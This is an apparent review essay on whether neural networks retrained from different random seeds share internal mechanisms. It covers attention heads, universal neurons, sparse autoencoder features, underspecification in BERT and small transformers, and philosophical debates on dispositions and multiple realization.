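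The residual stream was consistently more stable than the heads that feed into it. A simple explanation is that the heads in a layer all add their outputs to the same stream, so two runs can divide the work differently and still reach the same total, just as 2 + 5 and 3 + 4 both equal 7. The size of the difference is hard to interpret, though, because Bali and colleagues compared residual streams with CKA, which ignores rotations, while the head score does not ignore them.

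### When heads form and where

Trott tracked previous-token heads through training in 36 Pythia models, nine seeds at each of four sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. A head's score on a sentence is the average share of attention that each token after the first gives to the one before it. At each of 16 checkpoints, Trott recorded the highest score that any head in the model reached on sentences from ten English stories. A single smooth curve fitted to all 36 models explained 95% of the variation in these scores. The scores rose between steps 512 and 2,000, within the first 1.4% of training. In larger models, they started rising a little earlier, rose more steeply and reached a higher peak.

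Trott also reports that the curves of two seeds of the same size had an average correlation of 0.99, against 0.95 for models of different sizes. Any two curves that start low, rise once and level off will correlate strongly, so these figures are weaker evidence of similarity than they seem. The timing is also approximate. Twelve of the 16 checkpoints are at or before step 1,000, and the gaps between them roughly double each time, so two models that seem to change together could do so at steps that differ by a factor of two.

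These heads formed in less consistent layers. In the smallest models, which have six layers, the strongest previous-token heads formed in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others.

In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) studied attention heads that help a model determine which sense of a word applies, such as whether "lamb" means meat ("marinated lamb") or an animal ("friendly lamb"). They measured the model's performance by how well the distances between a word's representations in different sentences predicted people's judgments of how related the meanings were. In the main release of Pythia-14M, two heads in layer 3 attended strongly from the noun to the word that determines its meaning. Disabling them reduced performance by a larger percentage than disabling other heads in that layer, a difference of about 21 percentage points.

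Rivière and Trott then looked for heads that attend to the disambiguating word in nine more Pythia-14M models trained from different seeds. In all nine, performance changed sharply at similar checkpoints, and the largest changes in attention came between steps 1,000 and 2,000. The head that attended most to the word was in layer 3 in about half the models and in layer 4 in the rest. They take this difference as a sign that different mechanisms may support the same ability, even in models with the same architecture and training data.

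That reading goes somewhat beyond the evidence. The same kind of head one layer later could belong to the same kind of circuit. Rivière and Trott disabled heads only in the main releases, so it isn't known whether the layer-4 heads serve the same function. The finding may also overlap with Trott's. In the test sentences, the disambiguating word always comes directly before the noun. When Rivière and Trott changed a phrase to the form "friendly sort of lamb", one of the two layer-3 heads attended mainly to "of", so it was largely a previous-token head. The other kept attending to "friendly". Both studies used the same nine Pythia-14M seeds, so they may partly be reporting the same split between layers 3 and 4.

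Results from the larger Pythia-410M suggest that it is harder to know which head to look for in a refit of a larger model. Pythia-410M had heads that found the disambiguating word in several positions and sentence types, but disabling six of the best candidates had an effect about 30 times smaller than in Pythia-14M. In the layer whose representations performed best, disabling the candidates had no more effect than disabling control heads. Other heads probably do much the same job.

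### Neurons that recur across seeds

Comparing individual neurons is a stricter test than comparing attention heads. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared neurons across five GPT-2 Small models, and across five GPT-2 Medium models, on 100 million tokens of text. Within each size, they kept the architecture and data fixed and varied only the seed to get a best case, assuming that models with more differences would share less.

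For each neuron $i$ in one model, they found the most strongly correlated neuron in each of the other four. The best of many thousands of correlations will be fairly high by luck, so they subtracted a baseline:

$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{m}\Big(\max_j \rho_{ij}^{(m)} - \max_j \bar{\rho}_{ij}^{(m)}\Big)$$

Here $\rho_{ij}^{(m)}$ is the correlation with neuron $j$ of model $m$, and $\bar{\rho}_{ij}^{(m)}$ is the same correlation after randomly mixing each layer's neurons. They called a neuron universal if the result exceeded 0.5, a cutoff they acknowledge isn't principled.

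In GPT-2 Medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) were universal, meaning that they had close counterparts in copies of the model trained from other random seeds. The share was about the same in Pythia-160M but 4.16% in GPT-2 Small. A neuron with a close counterpart in one copy usually had one in all of them, and the counterparts tended to be at a similar depth. Universal neurons were mostly easy to interpret. One fires when the previous token contains a comma, another fires in medical text, and another lowers the probability of numbers that look like years. They fire rarely but have large weights, which suggests that the model relies on them, since weight decay would otherwise have shrunk those weights.

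*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed universal neurons through training in five GPT-2 models. They appeared early and grew in number, especially in deeper layers, and over 80% of those at one checkpoint were still universal at the next. Disabling them significantly increased the loss.

These low figures suggest that most single neurons are the wrong unit for comparing language models. They don't show that more than 95% of the computation differs between seeds, because a count of matching neurons misses cases where differently sized groups of neurons cover the same range, as Li and colleagues suggested for vision networks.

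### Dictionaries have seeds too

Sparse autoencoders are meant to provide a better unit of analysis than the neuron, but the features they learn also depend on a random seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025) measured this dependence in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They varied only the autoencoder's starting weights and kept the language model, the data and the data order fixed. Their results therefore don't directly measure differences between language models.

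Each dictionary entry has an encoder direction, which determines when it activates, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the reconstruction. Paulo and Belrose paired the entries of two dictionaries one to one to maximize total similarity, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted an entry as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Two dictionaries of 32,768 entries for a layer of Pythia-160M shared only 42% of their entries, and two of about 131,000 entries for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. When they trained nine dictionaries for the Pythia layer, about 35% of the entries in a typical one appeared in none of the other eight.

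Many of the unshared entries were meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its assigned partner in the other dictionary responded to something unrelated. Larger dictionaries shared a smaller fraction of their entries, and longer training increased that fraction. Overlap was also higher for autoencoders that encourage sparsity with a penalty than for those that allow a fixed number of active entries. Earlier work on GPT-2 had found more than 90% overlap using smaller dictionaries trained with a sparsity penalty.

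Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up a model's activity rather than a list of the features the model really uses. Their figures are a rough upper limit for comparisons between models, since dictionaries from two separately trained models are unlikely to agree more than two dictionaries for the same model.

### Dictionaries that transfer after a rotation

One way around this problem is to train a single dictionary and test it on several models. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) does this with nine seeds of Pythia-70m and a toy transformer of about 104,000 parameters that tracks nested brackets. Both models are small, and McCann, an independent researcher, is the paper's only author.

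McCann scored each reconstruction by explained variance, which is 1 if the reconstruction is perfect and 0 if it is no better than always predicting the average. A dictionary trained on one Pythia seed had average scores on the others between −2.11 and 0.75, depending on the layer, and below zero from the third layer on. McCann then used the Procrustes method to find the rotation that best aligns the two models' activity on one batch of text. After this rotation, the same dictionary scored between 0.85 and 0.99.

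According to McCann, the rotations look completely random, as if each run had picked its internal coordinates by chance. One piece of evidence is the distance between a rotation $R$ and the identity matrix $I$, which leaves everything in place. In $d$ dimensions,

$$\lVert R - I\rVert^2 = 2d - 2\,\mathrm{tr}(R)$$

where $\mathrm{tr}(R)$ is the sum of the diagonal entries. For a random rotation this sum is close to zero, so with $d = 512$ the distance should be about $\sqrt{1{,}024}$, or 32. The measured average was 31.99. A mere reordering of the coordinates that left none in place would also give exactly 32, so McCann checked for this too. The rotations were only about 7% closer to the nearest reordering than to the identity, which is what chance predicts.

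A model drifts in this way even within a single training run. A dictionary trained on one Pythia model at step 3,000 scored −0.86 on the same model at step 143,000, and applying a rotation raised the score to 0.73.

The high scores after rotation are weaker evidence of shared features than they seem. In the toy model, McCann gave the dictionary random noise with the same average and covariance (the pattern of spread and correlation) as the real activity. The dictionary reconstructed this noise with a score of 0.94 to 0.98, only slightly below the 0.98 to 0.99 it scored on rotated activity from another seed. So a high score mainly shows that the rotation lined up the overall spread of activity in the two models.

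McCann's comparison of individual features is more informative. It correlates each dictionary entry's activity in one Pythia seed with its activity in another on the same text. Depending on the layer, the average correlation was 0.01 to 0.08 before the rotation and 0.25 to 0.44 after it. With the rotation applied, 15% to 51% of entries reached a correlation of 0.5. The remaining difference looks large for individual features, although McCann calls it small and says that rotation explains most of the difference between seeds.

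Another of McCann's results is hard to reconcile with random rotations. When each Pythia seed had its own dictionary, at least 99% of decoder directions in the intermediate layers had a counterpart with a cosine similarity above 0.5 before any rotation was applied, and the average best match was 0.91 to 0.93. Decoder directions belong to the same space as the activity, so a random rotation should change them too. With about 4,000 random directions in 512 dimensions, the best match would typically be around 0.16. McCann proposes that the decoders match while the encoders read from a rotated frame, but this doesn't explain why the rotation would leave the decoders unchanged. Training the autoencoders from a shared starting point could produce such matches. Paulo and Belrose learned that every autoencoder in one public collection had started from the same seed, and they suspect that this helped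 an earlier study match features across layers.

McCann also used the toy model to compare mechanisms more directly. After aligning four refits with the original as closely as possible by reordering heads and neurons and rotating the residual stream, McCann measured how much the loss changed when each of ten components was replaced by its average output. The effects in the original had a correlation of only 0.52 to 0.69 with those in the refits, although the models' outputs were nearly the same. Either the refits divide the computation differently among their components or the alignment mismatched some heads, and ten components are too few to determine which.

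### Comparisons across model families

Some individual components recur across model families. *Successor Heads* (2023) reports attention heads that map an item in an ordered series to the next one, such as one number to the next. They appear in Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama-2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters. The paper calls this evidence for a weak form of universality.

The components behind a whole task can differ more. *Beyond Patching* (2026) looked at tasks that involve comparing numbers. In GPT-2 Small, the computation was concentrated in two attention heads. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, it involved five heads and an MLP component near the output. That MLP component also contributed to subject-verb agreement. But recalling facts in Pythia-160M depended mainly on one head.

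Comparing one GPT-2 model with one Pythia model can't separate the effect of model family from the effect of the seed. Other Pythia-160M seeds might also use two heads. The PolyPythias models include several seeds at this size, so researchers could check this.

*Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) compared three Pythia models with three Qwen2.5 models on indirect object identification. These are the five heads that contributed most in each:

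| Model | Layers of the top five heads |
|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 1, 3, 7, 8, 11 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0, 10, 12, 15, 23 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 16, 23, 24, 25, 27 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | all in 23 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | all in 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | all in 0 |

The paper concludes that architecture determines how concentrated a circuit is, because the pattern is the same within each model family and on a second task. But in the Qwen models, several attention heads share some of their parts, and disabling a shared part disables every head that uses it. The paper acknowledges that this concentrates the damage. The top five heads in each Qwen model are numbered consecutively, as they would be if they belonged to a single group, so the five entries may all describe the same intervention. The Qwen models are also alike only in how concentrated their circuits are, since the most important heads are in layer 23 in the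 smallest model and in layer 0 in the other two.

### Which levels repeat

The most repeatable finding across seeds is that new runs form previous-token heads at nearly the same point in training. A head's approximate depth also repeats fairly well, but its exact layer doesn't. Attention patterns match closely across runs near the input and less closely in the middle layers, where weight decay substantially affects the similarity. Residual stream activations are similar overall if the comparison allows for a rotation. Most single neurons have no close counterpart in another run. It's hard to tell whether dictionary features do, because the dictionaries themselves vary so much.

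The largest models in these comparisons of seeds have about 410 million parameters, and even at that size it is still unknown whether models trained from different seeds share complete circuits. Tigges and colleagues compared Pythia models of different sizes but did not retrain any one size from new seeds. One could test this directly by searching several times for the circuit for a task such as indirect object identification in each of the nine or ten available seeds of one Pythia model, then checking whether the connections between heads agree more across seeds than expected from repeated searches of a single model.

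## Whether a hidden difference in mechanism shows in behavior

Two networks that give the same outputs on every tested input may still differ on untested inputs. This is the usual argument that a difference in mechanism can matter in practice. If the outputs never differed, the difference in mechanism would seem to have no practical consequences for someone who only uses the networks.

A hidden difference in mechanism shows in the behavior of some networks but not others. Reordering a network's hidden units never changes its answers, but other networks agree on all inputs that resemble their training data and give opposite answers on new kinds of input. It is still unclear how often changing the seed produces this kind of disagreement.

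### Two rules that fit the same data

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) studied networks that label strings of parentheses true or false. Under a counting rule, a string is true if it has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. A nesting rule also requires that, reading from left to right, the closing parentheses never outnumber the opening ones.

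| String | Opening minus closing, so far | Counting rule | Nesting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | 1, 2, 1, 0 | true | true |
| `()()` | 1, 0, 1, 0 | true | true |
| `((()` | 1, 2, 3, 2 | false | false |
| `())(` | 1, 0, −1, 0 | true | false |

The two rules agree on 12 of the 16 strings of length four. A network trained and tested only on those 12 can get a perfect score with either rule. Testing it on any of the other four would show which rule it follows, provided these are the only two candidates.

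A rule in this sense is less specific than a mechanism, because a network could implement the same rule in several ways. If two networks disagree on a new string, we have to examine their internals to find out how their computations differ.

### One hundred copies of BERT

*BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) is the best-known demonstration with a real language task. McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned BERT, an early transformer language model, 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Every run used the same pretrained weights, and only the starting weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples changed.

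On the standard test, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two models typically gave the same answer to 93.1% of the questions. McCoy and colleagues then used HANS, a diagnostic set that catches models relying on shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that the first sentence implies the second whenever it contains all the second sentence's words. This gives the wrong answer for "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". On such swaps, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% and averaged 19%, where guessing would give 50%. On a similar type of question with prepositional phrases, it ranged from 4% to 76%. But all 100 models failed on some types of question, such as those with a passive first sentence, where none scored above 4%.

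McCoy and colleagues concluded that the models had learned very different representations of syntax, but they inferred this from the answers and didn't examine the models' internals. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) cites an internal difference that later researchers found. Sorting the 100 models by accuracy on these questions gives essentially the same two groups as sorting them by loss barriers, so the models that generalize and those that use the shortcut lie in separate low-loss regions. That makes a lasting internal difference more likely, but a loss barrier doesn't show what either group computes.

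In *The Heuristic Core*, Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024) fine-tuned BERT on the same task and pruned one finished model 12 times, each time removing half of its parts. The 12 smaller networks stayed within about 3 points of the full model on the standard test, but their accuracy on one type of HANS question ranged from 4.1% to 50.2%. All 12 kept the same nine attention heads. Four of these heads attend between repeated words in the two sentences, which the shortcut requires.

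Deleting three of these nine heads made the model rely less on syntax, cutting its accuracy on swaps from 86.7% to 3.6%, while the standard score fell only from 83.3% to 80.4%. The model's better solution evidently builds on the heads that detect repeated words. This identifies only part of the mechanism, in one model, but it suggests that a copy of BERT that handles swaps may share most of its mechanism with one that doesn't, and have added something to it.

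Bhaskar and colleagues also found that accuracy on HANS begins to rise long after accuracy on the standard test has leveled off. McCoy and colleagues stopped training after three passes through the data, so some of the spread among their runs may come from runs being at different stages of the same learning process. The separate low-loss regions are evidence that this is not the full explanation.

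### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, treated such results as cases of a general problem. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data.

They distinguish underspecification from a fault that helps a model fit the training data. Doctors sometimes draw ink marks around skin lesions they suspect are cancerous. If the marks predict cancer in the training photographs, any well-trained model should use them, and retraining would reproduce the fault. When training is underspecified, models with and without the fault fit the data equally well, so whether it appears depends on the seed. By this criterion, BERT's failure on passives looks like a fault that retraining would reproduce,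 while its failure on swaps looks like underspecification.

Their simplest example is a model of an epidemic. With $N$ people, of whom $S$ are susceptible and $I$ infected, infections change at the rate

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \beta\,\frac{I}{N}\,S - \frac{I}{D}$$

where $\beta$ is the transmission rate and $D$ is how many days a person stays infectious. Early on, almost everyone is susceptible, so infections grow at a rate of $\beta - 1/D$, and early data determine only that difference. Suppose it is 0.1 per day. One fit could have $D = 5$ and $\beta = 0.3$, and another could have $D = 20$ and $\beta = 0.15$. Both match the early data equally well, but the first implies that about 6% of the population will be infected at the peak and the second implies 30%.

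D'Amour and colleagues then retrained several practical systems and compared the spread on a standard test with the spread on a stress test, which uses inputs that the training data don't represent well:

| Models | What varied | Standard test | Stress test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 ResNet-50 image classifiers | Seed | 75.9% correct, standard deviation 0.1 | Pixelated images: 19.7%, standard deviation 2.4 |
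| 30 BiT image classifiers | Fine-tuning seed and type of starting weights | 86.2%, standard deviation 0.1 | Altered contrast: 46.2%, standard deviation 1.9 |
| 100 BERT models rating sentence similarity | Seeds for pretraining and fine-tuning | Correlation with human ratings: 0.87 to 0.90 | Gender correlation: 0.3 to 0.7 |
| 100 BERT models resolving pronouns | Seeds for pretraining and fine-tuning | 96.0% to 96.5% | Gender correlation: 0.26 to 0.51 |

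The gender correlation compares how strongly a model associates each profession with women to how many women work in it. The 100 BERT models for each task came from fine-tuning five separately pretrained models 20 times each.

D'Amour and colleagues also fine-tuned ten copies of a model that detects eye disease. Performance varied more across the copies on images from a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test. The evidence was weaker for ten copies of a model that classifies skin conditions. Only one skin type showed more variation in accuracy than chance would easily explain, and they call that result exploratory.

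None of these experiments identified a mechanism. Two classifiers might handle pixelated images differently because they rely on different features or on the same features in slightly different proportions. In the epidemic example, both forecasts come from the same equation with different constants, so even a large difference in behavior doesn't require a different kind of mechanism.

Small spreads between seeds can also come from the choice of test questions. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on a paraphrase task. The smaller model's error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 points between runs, but the estimated standard deviation with an unlimited supply of test questions was only 0.21, so most of the apparent difference between seeds came from the choice of questions. For the larger model, the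 figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so nearly all of the difference was real. This kind of noise can't explain the result on swaps, where the models differed by as much as 66 points. HANS has 1,000 questions of each type, which gives a sampling error of less than 2 points.

### Competing rules of grammar

More recent experiments train small models from scratch on data that leave two rules open, which makes it easier to see what the seed decides. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained transformers to turn statements into questions. One possible rule moves the first auxiliary verb to the front, and the other moves the main clause's auxiliary. Both rules turn "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into a question beginning "Does my unicorn move". For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", they differ:

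- First auxiliary: "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"
- Main auxiliary: "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?"

The rules gave the same answer to every question in the training data. Qin and colleagues also trained the models to copy statements, and varied the kinds of statement between datasets. They trained models with 50 seeds on each dataset, and every model scored 100% on the kinds of question it had seen in training.

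When no copied statement had a clause in the middle, like "who doesn't sing" in the example, the model didn't learn the main-auxiliary rule with any of the 50 seeds. When every copied statement had one, the model learned the rule with most seeds. When only some did, the outcome depended more on the seed. Some runs settled on one rule and ended at either 0% or 100% accuracy on the questions that separate the two rules. In others, accuracy on those questions kept swinging between high and low until training stopped, even though accuracy on familiar questions stayed constant.

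The variety of the copied statements also mattered. In data that favored the main-auxiliary rule, models memorized with fewer than 5 distinct sentence structures and reliably settled on the rule with at least 50. The unstable runs appeared mostly between 5 and 20.

Qin and colleagues inferred the rules entirely from the models' outputs. If a run settles, its outputs are reasonable evidence of which rule it follows, but not of how it carries out the rule. If a run's behavior keeps fluctuating, it may be a mistake to ask which rule that seed learned, since stopping a few thousand steps later could give another answer. Seeds mattered most when the data were ambiguous in a particular way. When the data clearly favored one rule, the data alone were nearly enough to predict the behavior.

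### Abilities that only some seeds acquire

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) found a similar split in whether models acquire an ability at all. They trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using 200 seeds at each model size, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs split into a group that mostly failed and a group that mostly succeeded.

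Variation between seeds can make progress look more sudden than it is. If the share of successful runs rises from 40% to 60% as models grow, the most common result changes from failure to success, although the odds have shifted only moderately. A researcher who trains one model of each size could see a jump, a smooth rise or a temporary decline, depending on the seed.

To try this with a pretrained language model, they replaced the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B with random weights and trained it further, 80 times for each mixture of data. They tested the resulting models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing gives 25%. When 5% of the further training data were exam questions, most models scored near zero because they didn't answer in the required format. At 10%, the models split into two groups, one near zero and one at 25% or higher. Above 20%, all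 80 scored around 25% or better. At 10%, a model three times as large was in the upper group every time. So the seed mattered much more near a threshold than beyond it, at least for the modest ability to answer in the right format.

Zhao and colleagues still found two groups when they measured loss on the exam instead of counting right answers, so pass-or-fail scoring didn't create the split. The distribution of training loss across the 80 runs had a single peak and wouldn't have revealed the split. As in the grammar experiments, the researchers inferred from performance that some models had learned something others hadn't, but didn't trace the computation.

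Averages can hide this kind of split. *Protoreasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) reports that its four-layer models sometimes alternated between complete failure and perfect success depending on the seed, and it averages over ten seeds to reduce the noise. If five models failed completely and five scored perfectly, the average would be 50%, a score that none of the ten models got. Biderman and colleagues point out that researchers who average over seeds implicitly treat the differences between them as noise that needs no explanation.

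### Predicting behavior from attention

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues studied whether models' internal patterns on familiar inputs could predict their behavior on unfamiliar ones. They trained 270 transformers on the parentheses task, with 15 seeds for each of 18 configurations. All were at least 99% accurate on familiar strings. They then tested the models on 1,000 strings with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses in an order that broke the nesting rule.

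Some models followed the counting rule on these strings and others mostly followed the nesting rule. Another 18, all with one layer and no weight decay, unexpectedly labeled a string true if it began with an opening parenthesis. They can't have used this rule on familiar strings, because it mislabels about half of the false ones. Li and colleagues suggest that a circuit from early in training survives in these models and that a later one overrides it only on familiar inputs. They haven't isolated either circuit.

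For the other models, they examined how much each head attended to every position in a familiar string. Some heads reliably distinguished positions where closing parentheses outnumbered opening ones from the rest. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head followed the nesting rule on most of the unfamiliar strings, but only 68% of the models that followed the rule had such a head.

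A model's configuration often predicted its behavior even better than its attention heads did. Li and colleagues scored predictors by how often they ranked a nesting model above a non-nesting one, where chance is 0.5. Depth, width and weight decay together scored 0.95, compared with 0.85 for the attention heads. For configurations the predictor had never seen, the scores fell to 0.54 and 0.73 respectively. Examining the attention heads was therefore most useful when there was no record of how similar models had behaved.

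A second experiment comes closer to varying only the seed. Its 79 models shared a configuration and were trained to form questions, as in Qin and colleagues' work. Here, the attention head that helps predict behavior attends to the main auxiliary. Going by the published rates, about 45 of the 59 models with this head followed the main-auxiliary rule, as did about 8 of the 20 without it. The association is real, but predictions about a single model based on this head would often be wrong.

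Li and colleagues also tested whether the heads cause the behavior they predict, by forcing them to attend equally to all earlier positions. In the parentheses models, two types of head predicted the nesting rule, but disrupting one type made models follow the rule less and disrupting the other made them follow it more. In the question models, the disruption changed accuracy by less than one percentage point. So the heads help predict which rule a model follows, but the mechanism that carries out the rule remains mostly unidentified.

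In this study, a rule and an attention pattern tend to occur together, with many exceptions, and two models can follow the same rule while the same kind of attention head helps one and hinders the other. The results therefore don't fully support Biderman and colleagues, who cite the study as evidence that clusters of behavior on unfamiliar inputs correspond to different internal mechanisms.

The study also found that disrupting attention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, even in models where it substantially changed the answers to unfamiliar ones. The correlation between the two effects was just 0.24. A part can therefore look unimportant in circuit research that uses only familiar inputs, yet determine what the model does on unfamiliar ones.

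### Different mechanisms with the same answers

On some tasks, networks with different mechanisms answer every question correctly, so the difference can't show in their answers. Zhong and colleagues' Models A and B both solve every addition problem modulo 59, so the input pairs on which the pizza algorithm is weak can be detected only from the output scores (logits) or by damaging the network. Networks that compose permutations of five objects perfectly can also use different representations.

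This is harder to establish for language tasks, because nobody can test every input. *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning* (2020) fine-tuned BERT with five seeds on each of several tasks and recorded which heads survived pruning. Agreement between seeds on the same task was low, with a kappa of 0.15 to 0.32. Some of that disagreement probably comes from the pruning, since Bhaskar and colleagues obtained different subnetworks from a single model. Those subnetworks also scored similarly on the standard test but differently on HANS, so similar scores are poor evidence that a difference in mechanism will stay hidden.

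Two networks with identical outputs today could respond differently to the same further training if, as *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) argues, a network's internal representations affect its ability to keep learning. The paper proposes that networks often contain several separate mechanisms for what should be one function, and that these become tangled with unrelated functions.

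### When testing outputs is enough

If researchers can test every input, they can learn everything about the network's outputs without examining its internals. This is possible for addition modulo 59 but for very few practical tasks.

Testing a sample is often enough if the network will be used on inputs from the same source as the test. Suppose two networks agree on $n$ inputs drawn at random from that source. If they disagreed on a share $q$ of all such inputs, the chance of seeing no disagreement would be $(1-q)^n$, which falls below 5% once $q$ exceeds about $3/n$. So agreement on 1,000 inputs is good evidence that the networks disagree on fewer than 0.3% of all inputs from that source, whatever their mechanisms. But this bound doesn't apply to inputs from other sources, as the BERT results on HANS show. A sample can also easily miss rare failures. Ruling out a disagreement that occurs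 once in a million inputs would take about three million tests.

Behavioral tests can also determine which rule a network follows if someone can name the candidates and construct inputs on which they differ. A set of 1,000 well-chosen strings, out of about 1.5 trillion strings of parentheses with an even length of up to 40, was enough to distinguish the counting rule from the nesting rule. The same strings revealed the unexpected rule about the first symbol, because 18 models gave nearly identical answers that fit neither of the expected rules. Average accuracy would not have identified this rule, because it scores about 55% and some deeper models passed through the same score during training without following it.

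Examining a network's internals is most useful when nobody can list the possible rules or obtain the unfamiliar inputs in advance. It is also necessary for editing a network or monitoring its internal activity. Behavioral tests are still needed, however. Li and colleagues learned how reliable their attention patterns were only by checking them against the models' answers to unfamiliar strings.

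## What several causal bases mean for a shared disposition or goal

Zhong and colleagues' Models A and B share the disposition to produce the sum modulo 59 of any two numbers from 0 to 58. They seem to compute it differently, one by averaging points on a circle and the other by multiplying coordinates. Philosophers have argued for decades about what things have in common when they share a disposition but not its basis, mostly using glass, minerals and pain as examples.

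### Fragility in two materials

Prior, Pargetter and Jackson (1982) argue in *Three theses about dispositions* that every disposition has a causal basis, is distinct from that basis, and itself causes nothing.

One of their arguments for distinctness starts from the fact that a disposition can have different bases in different objects. Bucknell (2015), in *Dispositions*, illustrates it with glass panes and shellac records. Suppose panes are fragile because of a type of molecular bonding, α, and records because of a crystalline structure, β. If fragility were identical to each basis, the bases would have to be identical to each other:

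$$\text{fragility} = \alpha \ \text{ and }\ \text{fragility} = \beta \ \Rightarrow\ \alpha = \beta$$

But α and β are different properties, so fragility can't be identical to both. By the same reasoning, the ability to add modulo 59 can't be identical to both averaging and multiplying. Prior and Jackson later proposed that a disposition is a second-order property, the property of having some property or other that causes the relevant behavior.

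An identity theorist can reply that a disposition is identical to its basis within each kind of object, so fragility can be α in glass and β in shellac without contradiction. *Sacrificing Natural Kinds* (Todorović and Bregant, 2025) credits David Lewis and Jaegwon Kim with using this strategy, called local reduction, for mental states. Stephen Mumford goes further and identifies each single instance of a disposition with an instance of its basis. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Prior objected that it isn't clear what an "instance" is if one object's instances of two different properties can be the same thing.

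The kind-by-kind reply is consistent, but it is less useful for networks than for glass. We can usually tell glass from shellac without knowing why either breaks. Two refits have the same architecture and data, so often only their mechanisms could put them in different kinds. It may be true that accurate addition in averaging networks is averaging, but nobody can apply this to a new network without first looking inside it.

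Prior, Pargetter and Jackson argue that their other two theses imply that dispositions cause nothing. If the basis is enough to make the glass break, a distinct property of fragility has no causal role left. This is controversial, since an event might have more than one sufficient cause. Still, "it gave the right sum because it is disposed to add correctly" is a poor explanation, much like the one Molière mocked, that opium puts people to sleep because it has a dormitive virtue.

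### Jade and pain

A disposition could explain little and still support good predictions. Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, argues that it cannot do so when its causal bases differ enough.

Kim's example is jade, a word that covers two minerals with different molecular structures, jadeite and nephrite. Suppose we have examined millions of samples of jade and all were green, which seems to be excellent evidence that jade is green. Then we check the records and find that every sample was jadeite. "Jade is green" makes a claim about each mineral, but our samples are evidence only for the claim about jadeite.

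Kim's term for what "jade" lacks is projectibility. A property is projectible if finding that some things with the property have a certain feature gives us reason to expect the feature in the next one. Kim supports the diagnosis with a short argument. Block (1996), in *Anti-Reductionism Slaps Back*, restates it with a medical example:

1. Suppose 50,000 people with arthritis have taken ibuprofen and it helped all of them. This strongly confirms that ibuprofen helps people with arthritis.
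2. Every one of these people also has "arthritis or lupus". If that category were projectible, the same cases would strongly confirm that ibuprofen helps people who have either disease.
3. That claim implies that ibuprofen helps people with lupus. So we would have evidence about lupus without having studied anyone who has it.

According to Kim, projecting from such a category goes wrong because arthritis and lupus, like the two minerals, aren't similar enough for evidence about one to count as evidence about the other. The word "or" isn't the problem, because we can describe any category that way. Emeralds are all either African or non-African, but that doesn't weaken the generalization that emeralds are green.

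Kim then applies this to pain. Suppose psychologists establish that sharp pains at random intervals make people anxious. Kim thinks this holds because of how human brains are wired, so we shouldn't expect it to hold for Martians whose pain has a very different physical basis. He concludes that human pain and Martian pain could each have their own science, but that there could be no single science of pain.

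The addition networks are a real case of this. With just three circles left, Model B still answered every question correctly, but Model A made mistakes. Someone who had studied only networks like Model B might have expected any network that adds modulo 59 to do as well as Model B did. Whatever Model B's exact mechanism is, the evidence from it was about networks of the same kind.

Kim also considers the objection that even members of one species may differ too much for local reduction to work. Kim replies that neuroscientists look for shared bases because they have good reason to think people's brains don't differ hugely in the relevant ways. Kim calls this similarity fortunate and says it could have been otherwise. Without it, each person's psychology would still depend on that person's brain, but the neural basis of any one person's mind might not be worth studying. Refits of a network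 could also differ hugely in the relevant ways, and their shared architecture alone doesn't rule this out.

### What Fodor and Block say in reply

Kim's main target was Jerry Fodor, who had argued in 1974 that psychology is an independent science because its categories don't line up with physical ones. Block reports one of the main points of Fodor's 1997 reply. Only jadeite and nephrite can be jade, but the list of possible bases for pain is open, because a silicon creature could be in pain even if no actual one is. Fodor thought Kim had overlooked this difference. Block answers that it makes Kim's argument stronger, which seems right, because if a category may include things nobody has thought of yet, there is more reason to worry about projecting from the examples at hand. The list of mechanisms for addition is also open, as far as anyone knows.

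Fodor was sure that psychology and economics have regularities despite the variety of underlying mechanisms, but he had no explanation for them. "I don't even know how to think about why", he wrote (quoted in Loewer 2009, *Why is there Anything Except Physics*).

Block begins to explain why evolution, learning and design often arrive at similar results. He argues that the laws of nature limit how one can build something that does a given job, and all three processes have to work within those limits. He calls this the Disney Principle, because teacups think and talk in Disney films, but anything that really thinks needs more structure than a teacup. Eyes that evolved separately, for instance, all need some transparent material in front.

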